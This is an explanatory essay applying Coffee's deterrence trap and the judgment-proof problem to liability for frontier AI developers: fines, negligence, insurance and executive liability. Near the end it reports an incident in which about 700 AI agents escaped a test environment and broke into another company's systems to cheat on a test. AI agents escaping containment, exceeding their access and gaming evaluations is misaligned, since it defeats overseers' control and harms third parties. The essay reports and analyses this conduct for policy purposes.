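# Coffee's deterrence trap and the limits of liability for AI developers

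## Why some companies cannot be fined enough to deter them

The deterrence trap arises when the fine needed to deter a company from breaking the law is larger than everything the company owns, so no fine can deter it. The law professor John C. Coffee Jr. named the problem in 1981. Economists study the related judgment-proof problem, in which a company could do more damage than it could pay for. The judgment-proof problem now comes up in debates about frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some of the harms people fear from these models would cost far more than any one developer could pay.

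Coffee (1981) agreed with most writers on corporate crime at the time that fines were too small, but he thought their complaint was shortsighted because it assumed that a large enough fine could be imposed. His title, *No Soul to Damn*, comes from a remark attributed to Baron Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, that a corporation has neither a soul to damn nor a body to kick.

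### The arithmetic of the trap

Coffee started from the economists' standard account of deterrence. A company weighs the gain *G* from an offence against the fine *F*, discounted by the probability *p* that the authorities catch and convict it. The product *pF* is the expected punishment cost, and the fine deters only if

*pF* > *G*.

If the gain is $1 million and the risk of conviction is 25%, the fine has to exceed $4 million. So far, low detection only means that fines must be larger. But a court cannot collect more than the company's wealth, *W*. A small company has no more to fear from a $5 million fine than from a $500,000 fine if it can pay neither. The largest expected punishment cost is therefore *pW*, and a cash fine can deter only if

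*p* > *G*/*W*.

In Coffee's example, a company with $10 million of wealth can gain $1 million from an offence. The ratio of gain to wealth, *G*/*W*, is 10%, so if the risk of conviction is below 10%, no fine the company can pay will deter it. At a risk of 8%, the necessary fine is $12.5 million ($1 million divided by 0.08). Even if the court takes everything the company owns, the expected cost is $800,000, which is less than the $1 million gain.

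The company would also have the $1 million it gained, so a court could take $11 million and the threshold would fall to about 9%, which is still above 8%. Coffee also points out that the company may have paid out its gains as dividends by the time it is convicted. Borrowing would not let it pay a much larger fine, because banks will hesitate to lend to a newly convicted company that will soon face civil suits. Paying in instalments reduces the real value of the fine unless the court charges high interest.

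People's wealth limits the fines they can pay too, but this matters much less because a court can threaten them with prison when fines are not enough. The stigma of a conviction is also a heavy penalty for a professional, though Coffee thought it affected companies less. Since a company cannot be imprisoned, it faces little besides financial penalties.

How often the trap occurs depends on whether *p* is low. Coffee thought it usually was, because the victims of many corporate crimes do not know that they are victims. People who buy a carcinogenic product are typically unaware of the hazard, and a government may never discover a tax fraud. He suspected that economists had overlooked this because they mostly studied price-fixing, which is unusually hard to hide because dozens of firms may take part and the cartel has to recruit or drive out each new competitor that its high prices attract.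 By contrast, a company can dump toxic waste illegally without outside accomplices and leave little evidence that it was responsible. Even after a crime is detected, prosecutors often have to prove that somebody acted knowingly, and safety and environmental offences involve questions of judgment that managers can rationalise to themselves.

The gains from an offence can be large. A $50,000 bribe might secure a $50 million defence contract. By an estimate that Coffee cites, a two-year delay in withdrawing the drug MER/29 brought its manufacturer an extra $7 million in sales. He imagined an offence with a gain of $10 million and a risk of conviction under 10%. Only a fine above $100 million would deter it, and he thought that few corporations, if any, could pay that much.

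The detection rate is the weaker half of this argument. Coffee concedes that nobody has even an approximate estimate of how much white-collar crime occurs or how often it ends in conviction, so his percentages are illustrations. The $100 million is easier to check, and for large companies it is out of date. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, put the cost to the chemical company DuPont of the environmental damage it caused at around a billion dollars. That is ten times Coffee's figure, while prices have risen only three- or fourfold since 1981. But the case does little to support fines. Shapira and Zingales conclude from DuPont's internal documents that polluting was a rational decision, because at reasonable odds of detection it was the best course for the company, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. DuPont had annual sales in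 the tens of billions of dollars and was nowhere near its wealth ceiling. The penalty it could expect was too small, which is the usual objection to fines that Coffee wanted to go beyond.

Some companies cannot pay multibillion-dollar bills. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) mentions three claims by the US Environmental Protection Agency for the cost of cleaning up toxic sites: $4.8 billion against Lyondell, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of what it had claimed. In any case, the trap depends on the ratio of the potential gain to the company's wealth, so a company a thousand times as rich as the one in Coffee's example, with an opportunity a thousand times as lucrative, has the same 10% threshold.

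The formula favours Coffee's argument by assuming that the company is indifferent to risk. A cautious manager might fear a rare but ruinous fine more than its expected value suggests. Coffee doubted this, citing role-playing experiments in which businessmen took bigger risks in small groups than alone. But he called the finding "frankly perplexing", and role-play is weak evidence of how managers behave when the company is really at stake.

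### Why courts stop short of the ceiling

Courts seldom impose fines close to the limit of a company's wealth, because large fines cause problems well below that limit. One is what Coffee called overspill, in which the cost of the fine passes through the company to other people. The shareholders lose first, then the bondholders and other creditors, whose claims become riskier. If the fine is severe enough to threaten solvency, the company cuts costs and lays off junior employees who got nothing from the crime. Where competition is weak, it may also raise its prices, so that the consumers the law exists to protect pay for the fine. Coffee argued that a fine can make a company shrink because almost all companies keep some marginal operations until a crisis forces them to reconsider, and because a company that has lost its working capital may have to cut back even its profitable operations.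 This answers an objection an economist might raise, that a fine is a sunk cost and so gives a company no reason to close operations that were worth running the day before.

Large penalties can also push innocent companies to settle. Suppose a plaintiff sues for $30 million and the company correctly judges that the claim has a 10% chance of success. Its expected cost is $3 million, so the company has reason to settle for $2.5 million even if it did nothing wrong. Lenders may add to the pressure by cutting off credit while the case is pending. In 1978 prosecutors charged the major forest products companies with fixing the price of corrugated containers, and private suits followed. Most of the defendants settled, for an estimated $310 million in all. Two of the largest, The Continental Group and Mead Corporation, pleaded not guilty and were acquitted. Coffee takes this as a sign that only the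 biggest companies could afford to fight. The evidence is suggestive at best, since an acquittal does not prove innocence, as he admits, and the companies that settled may have had weaker defenses.

Deterrence is also weakened by nullification, the tendency of judges, juries and prosecutors not to impose penalties they find too harsh. Coffee's main example is the electrical equipment price-fixing conspiracy of the 1950s, in which the average corporate fine was $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, or about 0.1% of its total profit. Between 1967 and 1970, when the maximum antitrust fine was $50,000 per count, Justice Department prosecutors asked for the maximum in fewer than a third of the cases they won. Coffee also describes how a company threatened with a $25 million fine might warn politicians and unions that it would close plants, leaving the judge to deal with the letters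 and the calls from Congress.

The electrical equipment fines show how far actual fines can fall below *W*, the upper bound in the inequality. General Electric could have paid many times more, so its fine does not illustrate the trap itself. But courts rarely impose fines close to *W*, and replacing it with the largest fine a court will impose in practice narrows the range of offences that fines can deter. At a 10% risk of conviction, a fine of $437,500 deters only offences that bring in less than $43,750. Coffee concluded that cash fines on companies worked mostly as "a kind of public morality tax", and he proposed other penalties, including fines paid in newly issued shares.

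### When the harm is larger than the company

Coffee's inequality has no term for the harm done, so a company can be in the trap even if its offence does only modest harm, as long as the offence is profitable and easy to hide. If conviction were certain, the trap in his example would disappear, because any fine above $1 million would deter the company.

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages it owes. Even certain detection does not solve this problem. Summers (1983), in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, analysed the economics of such injurers, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, extended the analysis to injurers who dislike risk and can buy insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because they would lose $30,000 either way.

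In the model, an injurer can spend *x* on care, and the chance of an accident, *q*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident would cause a loss *L*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *q*(*x*)*L*. Under strict liability, an injurer must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. But an injurer with assets *W* smaller than *L* can lose only *W*, so if it is indifferent to risk, it minimises *x* + *q*(*x*)*W* instead. It takes too little care because each reduction in the chance of an accident is worth less to it than to society.

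Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Suppose an accident would cost $2 billion, and $1 million of extra training would cut its probability from 2% to 1.5%. The training would prevent $10 million of expected harm but save the utility only $500,000 in expected liability, so the utility skips it. The decision to build is also distorted, because without the training the plant imposes $40 million of expected losses on other people, while the utility's expected liability is only $2 million.

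Negligence liability, under which an injurer pays only if it took too little care, deters better in this model. A utility that pays for the training owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, so it will spend $1 million on training to remove the whole $2 million of expected liability. With assets of only $40 million it would not, because the training would save it just $800,000 in expected liability. Negligence liability can therefore still deter a company whose assets fall somewhat short, but not one with a severe shortage.

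Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, argue that even this advantage may be an artefact of the model. In real litigation, a careless defendant can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. In the example, three quarters of accidents would have happened anyway. If the utility can prove which ones, skipping the training adds only $500,000 to its expected liability, and negligence deters it no better than strict liability.

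Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also distinguish two reasons an injurer may pay less than the harm it causes, which earlier writers had treated as one. An injurer who often escapes suit faces expected damages reduced by a percentage, while one without enough assets faces damages capped at what it owns. In the standard model, the two have the same effect on care. Their effects differ when care makes an accident smaller instead of rarer. A company with a one-in-ten chance of being sued still saves money, on average, by halving a $2 billion disaster. A company with only $100 million saves nothing by doing so, because it would lose everything either way, and it has no financial reason to reduce damage that would still exceed its assets.

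In both Coffee's deterrence trap and Shavell's judgment-proof problem, a company compares a benefit today with a capped loss multiplied by a small probability. In the deterrence trap this is the probability of getting caught, which better policing raises, while in the judgment-proof problem it is the probability of the accident itself, which deterrence is meant to lower.

An AI catastrophe is mainly the second kind of case. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares the possible damage with that of past disasters. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. An AI-assisted attack using an engineered virus or targeting infrastructure could be worse than either, and Friedman doubts that any AI firm could cover damages of that size. An essay in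 Noema similarly argues that if an AI system killed a million people, the award would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Investigators would be unlikely to overlook such an event, though they might struggle to trace it to a particular model. Coffee's low detection rates apply better to misconduct that might precede a catastrophe, such as a developer quietly skipping a safety test or misreporting the result.

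### What happened when owners got more protection

Because of limited liability, victims can often collect less than the combined wealth of everyone who profited. Shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts, which makes it easier for companies to raise money from investors who cannot watch them closely. Limited liability also generally protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts, so a corporate group can put its dangerous work in a thinly funded subsidiary and keep its other assets out of victims' reach. If Shavell is right, owners with more protection should take less care. Akey and Appel tested this on American factories in a 2021 *Journal of Finance* study.

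The study used a change in the law on toxic waste. Superfund, a 1980 federal statute, makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites, at an average cost of $43 million for those on the national priority list. Courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary that had run out of money. In some regions it was enough that the parent controlled the subsidiary, or could have. Elsewhere courts required an abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. This gave more protection to parents with plants in regions that had used the broader tests, and changed little for the others.

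Akey and Appel compared the two groups of plants from 1994 to 2003, using emissions that plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. The sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They mainly compared between plants with the same parent and between plants that emit the same chemical, which rules out many other explanations. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released about 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison group. Plants without a parent company in the data, which the ruling should not have affected, showed no increase.

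Plants polluted more because they cut back on prevention. Waste-reducing changes to equipment and processes became 15% to 17% less common. Cheaper measures such as better record-keeping did not change, which makes sense if owners were saving on investment. Neither output nor employment changed detectably, so extra production does not explain the extra pollution.

The size of the pollution effect is less certain than the range suggests. Nearly 85% of the observations record no ground pollution, and Akey and Appel kept them in the analysis by taking the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds. *Count (and count-like) data in finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) shows that estimates of this type have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign. The result on prevention supports the same conclusion and does not depend on that method, because its data record only whether a plant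 took a given step.

The pattern across companies also fits Shavell's account. Pollution rose and prevention fell mainly in the subsidiaries closest to insolvency, where a parent's protection is most likely to matter. The share of affected subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%, so the companies that had become less careful were also becoming less able to pay.

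## How to tell whether an AI developer is beyond the reach of a fine or a damages award

Whether damages can deter an AI developer depends on the size of the harm, the wealth a court could reach, the chance that the court holds the developer liable, and the gain from taking the risk. Checking them in that order helps, because the limit on what a court can collect matters only if the harm exceeds it.

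Suppose that a risky act, such as releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, raises the chance of a disaster by *r*. The disaster would cause harm *L*, the developer has wealth *W*, and if the disaster happens there is a chance *p* that a court makes the developer pay. The act then adds

*r* × *p* × (the smaller of *L* and *W*)

to the developer's expected damages, and damages deter it only if this is more than the gain *G*. A fine for the act itself does not have to wait for a disaster, so *r* drops out and the test becomes Coffee's.

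The harms in the table below are Friedman's figures for Hurricane Katrina and for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. The other numbers are invented. Releasing early gains the developer $100 million and raises the chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points. For now, we assume that a court would certainly hold the developer liable.

| Developer's wealth | Harm | Share it could pay | Added expected harm | Added expected damages |
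|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $125 billion | 16% | $250 million | $40 million |
| $20 billion | $16 trillion | about 0.1% | $32 billion | $40 million |
| $200 billion | $125 billion | 100% | $250 million | $250 million |
| $200 billion | $16 trillion | about 1% | $32 billion | $400 million |

The developer with $20 billion releases early in both cases, because it gains $100 million and its expected damages are only $40 million. The expected damages are the same for both disasters, although one is 128 times as large as the other.

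The developer with $200 billion waits in both cases, even though it could pay only about 1% of the larger harm. So the threat of damages can still deter a judgment-proof developer if the gain from releasing early is small enough. If that gain were $1 billion, the developer would go ahead in both cases. It would also go ahead if the gain were $100 million, the disaster were the size of Katrina and the chance of liability were only 30%, because its expected damages would fall to $75 million. The problem then would be the low chance of liability rather than the developer's wealth, since it could pay in full.

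### How much a court could collect

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could pay an unexpected liability of $20 billion. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. Most smaller startups, such as Mistral and Cohere, probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not seem to have the cash but might have been able to raise it from investors. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, but says it did not fund the research.

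Trout chose the $20 billion figure because it is roughly the most that any company can insure commercially, not as an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost. Hurricane Katrina caused more than six times that much damage, so a company that passes his test could still be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

His company figures are from mid-2025 and are badly out of date for Anthropic. He put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, cites media reports of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

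Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, and its operating loss was $693 million, according to the accounts it published that October when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its net loss of $80.7 billion makes it look close to ruin, but Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of this is an accounting charge, mostly on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the shares it has promised its lenders, and the company records the increase as a loss although it pays out no money.

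*Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $112.4 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $131 billion "on hand", perhaps because it includes short-term investments. In November, Anthropic (2026) offered 956 million of its own shares at $83 each, worth about $79 billion before costs. Together that makes $190 billion to $210 billion, leaving aside anything Anthropic has earned or spent since the date of those cash figures. It could pay Trout's $20 billion more than nine times over, or the cost of a disaster the size of Hurricane Katrina, but just over 1% of the cost of a Covid-sized pandemic.

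Victims might not get all of this money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and if the company failed, its suppliers could claim compensation for the broken contracts alongside the victims. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses. If a disaster triggered them, those parties would become creditors too.

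For deterrence, Anthropic's market value may be a better measure of *W* than its cash, because a damages award that wiped out the shareholders would cost them all of that value. The share offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Even that is only about 9% of $16 trillion. The valuation also rests on profits that investors expect, and a catastrophe might destroy those prospects long before a court ruled on damages. The fear of losing them gives the company a reason to be careful, but the threat of damages then adds little.

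OpenAI is harder to judge. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported results for 2025 as $13.07 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Investors were therefore already supporting a company whose annual loss was about the size of Trout's hypothetical award. This is some evidence that they would cover the award too, but they have more reason to pay for growth than for damages, which bring them nothing.

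A developer with a rich backer may still be unable to pay a large fine or damages award. Trout thought Elon Musk's company xAI was less likely to be judgment-proof than the other startups, partly because of Musk's fortune, which was then about $374 billion. But because of limited liability, a court could not normally make Musk pay the company's debts, so his fortune would help victims only if he chose to rescue the company.

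Insurance could raise the amount available to victims, but probably not by enough. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But it is consistent with Trout's estimate that American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which they also need for hurricanes and everything else they insure.

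### The chance that a court holds the developer liable

A developer that could pay in full may still expect to pay little if victims are unlikely to win. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that under current American law, negligence is the only kind of liability for accidents that clearly applies to AI developers. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, which would make it subject to the stricter rules for defective goods. Victims therefore have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury.

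The evidence of how careful a developer was is mostly inside the company, in test results and internal arguments over whether to release a model. Obtaining it takes time and expert help. Ramakrishnan does not expect this to defeat strong claims, because when a model behaves outrageously there is probably evidence of carelessness to find. He worries that the cost and uncertainty lower the settlements victims can get and may deter some from suing.

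Early lawsuits give his view some support. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, which later settled. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, accuse OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into a week. But each of these cases involves one person and one chatbot, and a pandemic or a power grid failure might be harder to trace to a model.

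van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, stress this problem of causation. Someone whose bank login a criminal steals with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Other companies may have modified the model or built the service around it. Where a third party misused the model, the developer can also argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, which generally defeats the claim.

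Developers may struggle to make that last argument, because they have predicted such misuse. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its most capable models could help people pursuing dangerous weapons, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). But van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from liability for misuse they could foresee. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would be enormous. If they did so after an AI catastrophe, the developer would pay less than it could afford, much as nullification kept General Electric's fine far below its wealth.

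Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil favours it because some dangerous behaviour may emerge in ways that no one can yet predict or prevent. He thinks a negligence claim would then fail, since there was no reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that a court could find it careless to release the model at all. That seems right in principle, though Ramakrishnan concedes that courts sometimes dismiss such claims without letting a jury decide.

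Courts could already impose strict liability by classing AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a town, but they are reluctant to add activities to that category. They are also less likely to include an activity that is common, so the argument will get weaker as more companies build models with dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan would keep the negligence standard but make negligence easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, the victim could get the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

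Congress could also change the liability rule. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that the publication Transformer described in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that means liability without proof of carelessness, it would raise *p* considerably. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, who might find evidence that victims could not get themselves. Neither change would raise the wealth ceiling.

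### Whether negligence still works beyond the ceiling

Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence because, as in Shavell's model, a developer facing ruin can escape liability by taking care. In one of his examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion chooses between a release with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Choosing the safer release saves the developer nothing under strict liability, but under negligence it might help persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care.

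In another of his examples, a developer with $5 billion faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. A basic one costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Adding each programme's cost to the remaining expected harm gives totals of $2.01 billion, $1.05 billion and $400 million, so the comprehensive programme is by far the best for society.

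Under strict liability, the developer counts only the $5 billion it could lose. It chooses the basic programme, which costs it $60 million including expected damages, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, a negligence rule would lead to a safer choice, because the developer could spend $50 million on that programme and owe no damages.

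But if the court demands the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, so it would go back to the basic one. The comprehensive programme would be its cheapest choice only if it had more than $30 billion to lose. Under strict liability the figure is not much higher, at $37.5 billion. Ramakrishnan claims only that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the better programmes, and that this incentive depends on how closely courts reward reductions in risk. His example supports that claim, but it does not show that negligence would make a poor developer take the right amount of care.

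Under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following the best safety practices offers some protection from bankruptcy. He also worries that the lawyers would have less influence over what the company does under strict liability, because they could not tell its leaders this.

### What the developer gains by taking the risk

The gain is probably the hardest part of the test to measure. Anthropic's reported revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If releasing a model a month early raised one month's revenue by a fifth, the developer would take in about $1.1 billion more before costs. That is more than the expected damages in every row of the table, including those for the developer with $200 billion. The fifth is a guess, but the example shows that growth can make risks more tempting to a developer even as it makes the developer better able to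 pay.

A developer that waits may also lose its place in the market. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warned in its filing that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position. Trout thinks such pressures distort developers' decisions at least as much as their inability to pay does. Developers' leaders say advanced AI will decide humanity's future, and a company that believes this will pay a great deal to build it first. Competition encourages some safety work, because customers want reliable products. It gives companies much less reason to fund research on rare catastrophes, which wins few customers and may benefit rivals as much as the company that pays for it.

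The finding surprised Trout, who had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem. He objects that the standard model counts only the money a company has now and leaves out the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. He also thinks Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He bases this on intuition, not evidence, and holding cash is not the same as expecting to lose it. But the test leads to a similar conclusion, that a developer will take the risk when the gain is large enough, even if it could pay for all the harm.

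### Fines that stop far below the ceiling

California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic takes in every eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue rate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

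Unlike in Coffee's trap, the company could pay a fine large enough to deter it, but these caps prevent the state from seeking one. Better detection would not help much, because even if the state caught every violation, a $1 million fine would deter only violations worth less than $1 million to the developer.

Suppose that hiding a bad test result is worth $100 million to a developer with $200 billion. By Coffee's formula, a large enough fine could deter it as long as the chance of conviction is above 0.05%. At a 10% chance, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion, or 0.5% of the developer's wealth. Sellers reports that Anthropic settled a copyright case for even more, $1.5 billion, and that its insurance did not cover the whole amount. A legislature could therefore make fines large enough to deter the richest developers by raising the cap. A startup with $500 million could not pay the same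 $1 billion fine.

Breaking these laws could still cost a developer much more than the fine. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that ignored its reporting duties might find it harder to defend itself if someone sued over an accident. But that threat depends on an accident happening, and a developer that hides a bad test result may reasonably expect none.

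## Punishing executives and shareholders when the company cannot pay

If hiding a bad test result were a crime, the people who hid it could go to prison, however little money their company had. Coffee argued that managers are easier to deter than companies, both because they can be imprisoned and because they usually gain much less from an offence, so a smaller penalty is enough to outweigh the gain. In his view, managers who break the law for their company rarely profit from it directly, partly because they hide what they did from their superiors.

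Founders with large stakes have more to gain. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares. At the offering price of $83, each stake is worth about $20 billion. A decision that raised the company's value by 1% would make each founder about $200 million richer, though all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A fine would have to be very large to outweigh that gain, but prison would still be a serious threat.

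### Why Coffee would punish the company too

Coffee does not think threatening managers with punishment is enough, because their employer can threaten them too. He imagines a division manager who will lose a foreign arms sale unless he bribes an official. The manager thinks a conviction would be three times as bad as dismissal. If he pays the bribe, he has a 25% chance of conviction, and if he refuses, he has a 75% chance of losing his job. Counting dismissal as 1, the expected harm to him from paying is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is equal to the expected harm from refusing, 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. If the risk of conviction were only 20%, paying the bribe would be better for him.

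A longer sentence would make the risk of conviction outweigh the risk of dismissal, but there are limits to how severe sentences can be, too. At a 5% risk, a conviction would have to be more than 15 times as bad as dismissal. Coffee (2022) notes in *Crime and the Corporation* that insider trading persists despite many successful prosecutions, and that few people would want to punish it with life sentences.

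Coffee thought most corporate crime happened at the lower and middle levels of management, because head offices set profit targets and left divisions to work out how to meet them. One of his examples is a chemical plant that dumped mercury into the Niagara River. The plant manager apparently feared that the company would close the plant if it had to pay for new equipment. An AI developer could put similar pressure on its staff by fixing a launch date and leaving a small team to finish the safety tests in time.

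The Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers that included Richard Posner, favoured punishing only the company. They argued that a company facing a large enough penalty will discipline its own staff. It is also better placed than the state to catch wrongdoers, since it already supervises its employees and can dismiss someone on suspicion alone.

Coffee replied that the deterrence trap often makes a large enough penalty impossible. A company that still expects to profit from an offence has little reason to supervise its staff more closely, and may see a convicted manager as unlucky. A penalty large enough to change this would also cause overspill. He found little evidence that large companies disciplined their senior executives.

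Coffee concluded that the law should punish both the company and the individual. In the bribery example, a penalty on the company could make it less willing to dismiss people who refuse to break the law. If the chance of dismissal fell from 75% to 40%, the manager would refuse to pay the bribe. If the law punished only individuals, companies could keep pressing managers to break the law and let a middle manager take the blame whenever the police investigated. Coffee's later article gives Boeing as an example. By his account, the company offered up its former chief test pilot to win a deal with prosecutors over the 737 Max airliner, and a jury acquitted the pilot.

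### Taking away executives' share awards

Senior executives are hard to convict even when they suspect a crime. Suppose a junior manager has been paying bribes abroad for years, and the executives above him suspected it but never encouraged it. To convict them of aiding the crime, prosecutors would have to prove that they meant to help. Coffee thinks that making mere carelessness a crime would come too close to punishing one person for what another did.

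In 2022 Coffee proposed a penalty that does not require convicting any executive. A court that convicts a company could put it on probation and forbid it to give senior managers more than a modest amount of shares or share options. The court might first have to find that the company's safeguards were poor or that managers foresaw some risk of lawbreaking. Coffee compares the penalty to frankpledge, a medieval English system that made a whole group answer for a member's crime. Managers would have a reason to watch their colleagues, including those they do not supervise.

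Coffee also thinks paying executives in shares can encourage crime. He cites Valeant, a drug company that bought the rights to medicines with no close competitor and raised some of their prices by 600% or more. Its chief executive received $1 million a year in cash, plus shares that depended on the return to shareholders over three years. He would get no shares if the return was below 15%, and 1.2 million shares if it was 45% or more. The contract rewarded him for raising the share price almost regardless of the consequences. Because the contract was so extreme, it is weak evidence about ordinary share awards.

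One objection is that good executives would leave. Coffee answers that much of their value comes from knowing their own company, though he makes an exception for a few stars, such as some traders. Leading AI researchers may be another exception, since much of what they know would be useful to a rival.

Prosecutors may also lack the leverage to insist on this penalty. They often settle with large companies through deferred prosecution agreements, in which they hold back charges if the company meets certain conditions. In *Clockwork Corporations*, Diamantis (2018) attributes their caution partly to the case of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that a conviction helped put out of business before the Supreme Court reversed the verdict. He would abolish corporate fines and have judges order companies to reform instead. Reform depends less on a company's wealth than a fine does, but it comes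 after the offence, so it is better suited to preventing a second offence than a first catastrophe.

Losing future share awards would be a real threat to executives who hide a test result at a thriving developer. It would matter much less after a catastrophe that bankrupted the company, because its shares would be worthless anyway.

### When an AI system does what would be a crime for a person

Criminal law is also hard to apply to AI developers because it usually requires a person with a guilty mind. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, describes an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part. A person who did this would have committed several crimes. But an AI system is not a legal person, and American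 law holds a company responsible for crimes committed by its employees but not for the actions of its software.

Diamantis proposes treating an AI system like an employee when a company controls it and benefits from what it does. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that a pattern may be hard to prove, and that the company's guilt would not depend on how good its safeguards were.

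He would instead create an offence of failing to prevent harm, modelled on a British law about fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. They would not have to show that anyone intended the harm. The company could escape conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions, which puts the burden of proof on the side that has the evidence.

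A fine for the new offence would also be limited by the offender's wealth. Slabe expects few convictions and mainly wants to change how developers behave. A conviction could also let a court order a developer to withdraw a model, which would reduce the danger directly.

To threaten executives with prison, lawmakers would need an offence that applies to them personally. Slabe cites two Supreme Court cases, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), which upheld convictions of senior officers for violations they had neither committed nor necessarily known about. An officer could avoid conviction by showing he had been powerless to prevent the violation. But the court has largely limited offences that require no guilty mind to regulatory crimes with modest penalties, and such penalties would weaken Coffee's argument about prison. In Australia, by contrast, an officer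 can face up to 25 years in prison when negligence causes a death at work, under laws Slabe helped introduce.

Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman in which Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for harms from ChatGPT. Personal liability could make an executive more careful, though damages can't take more than Altman owns. Uthmeier has also widened his investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026).

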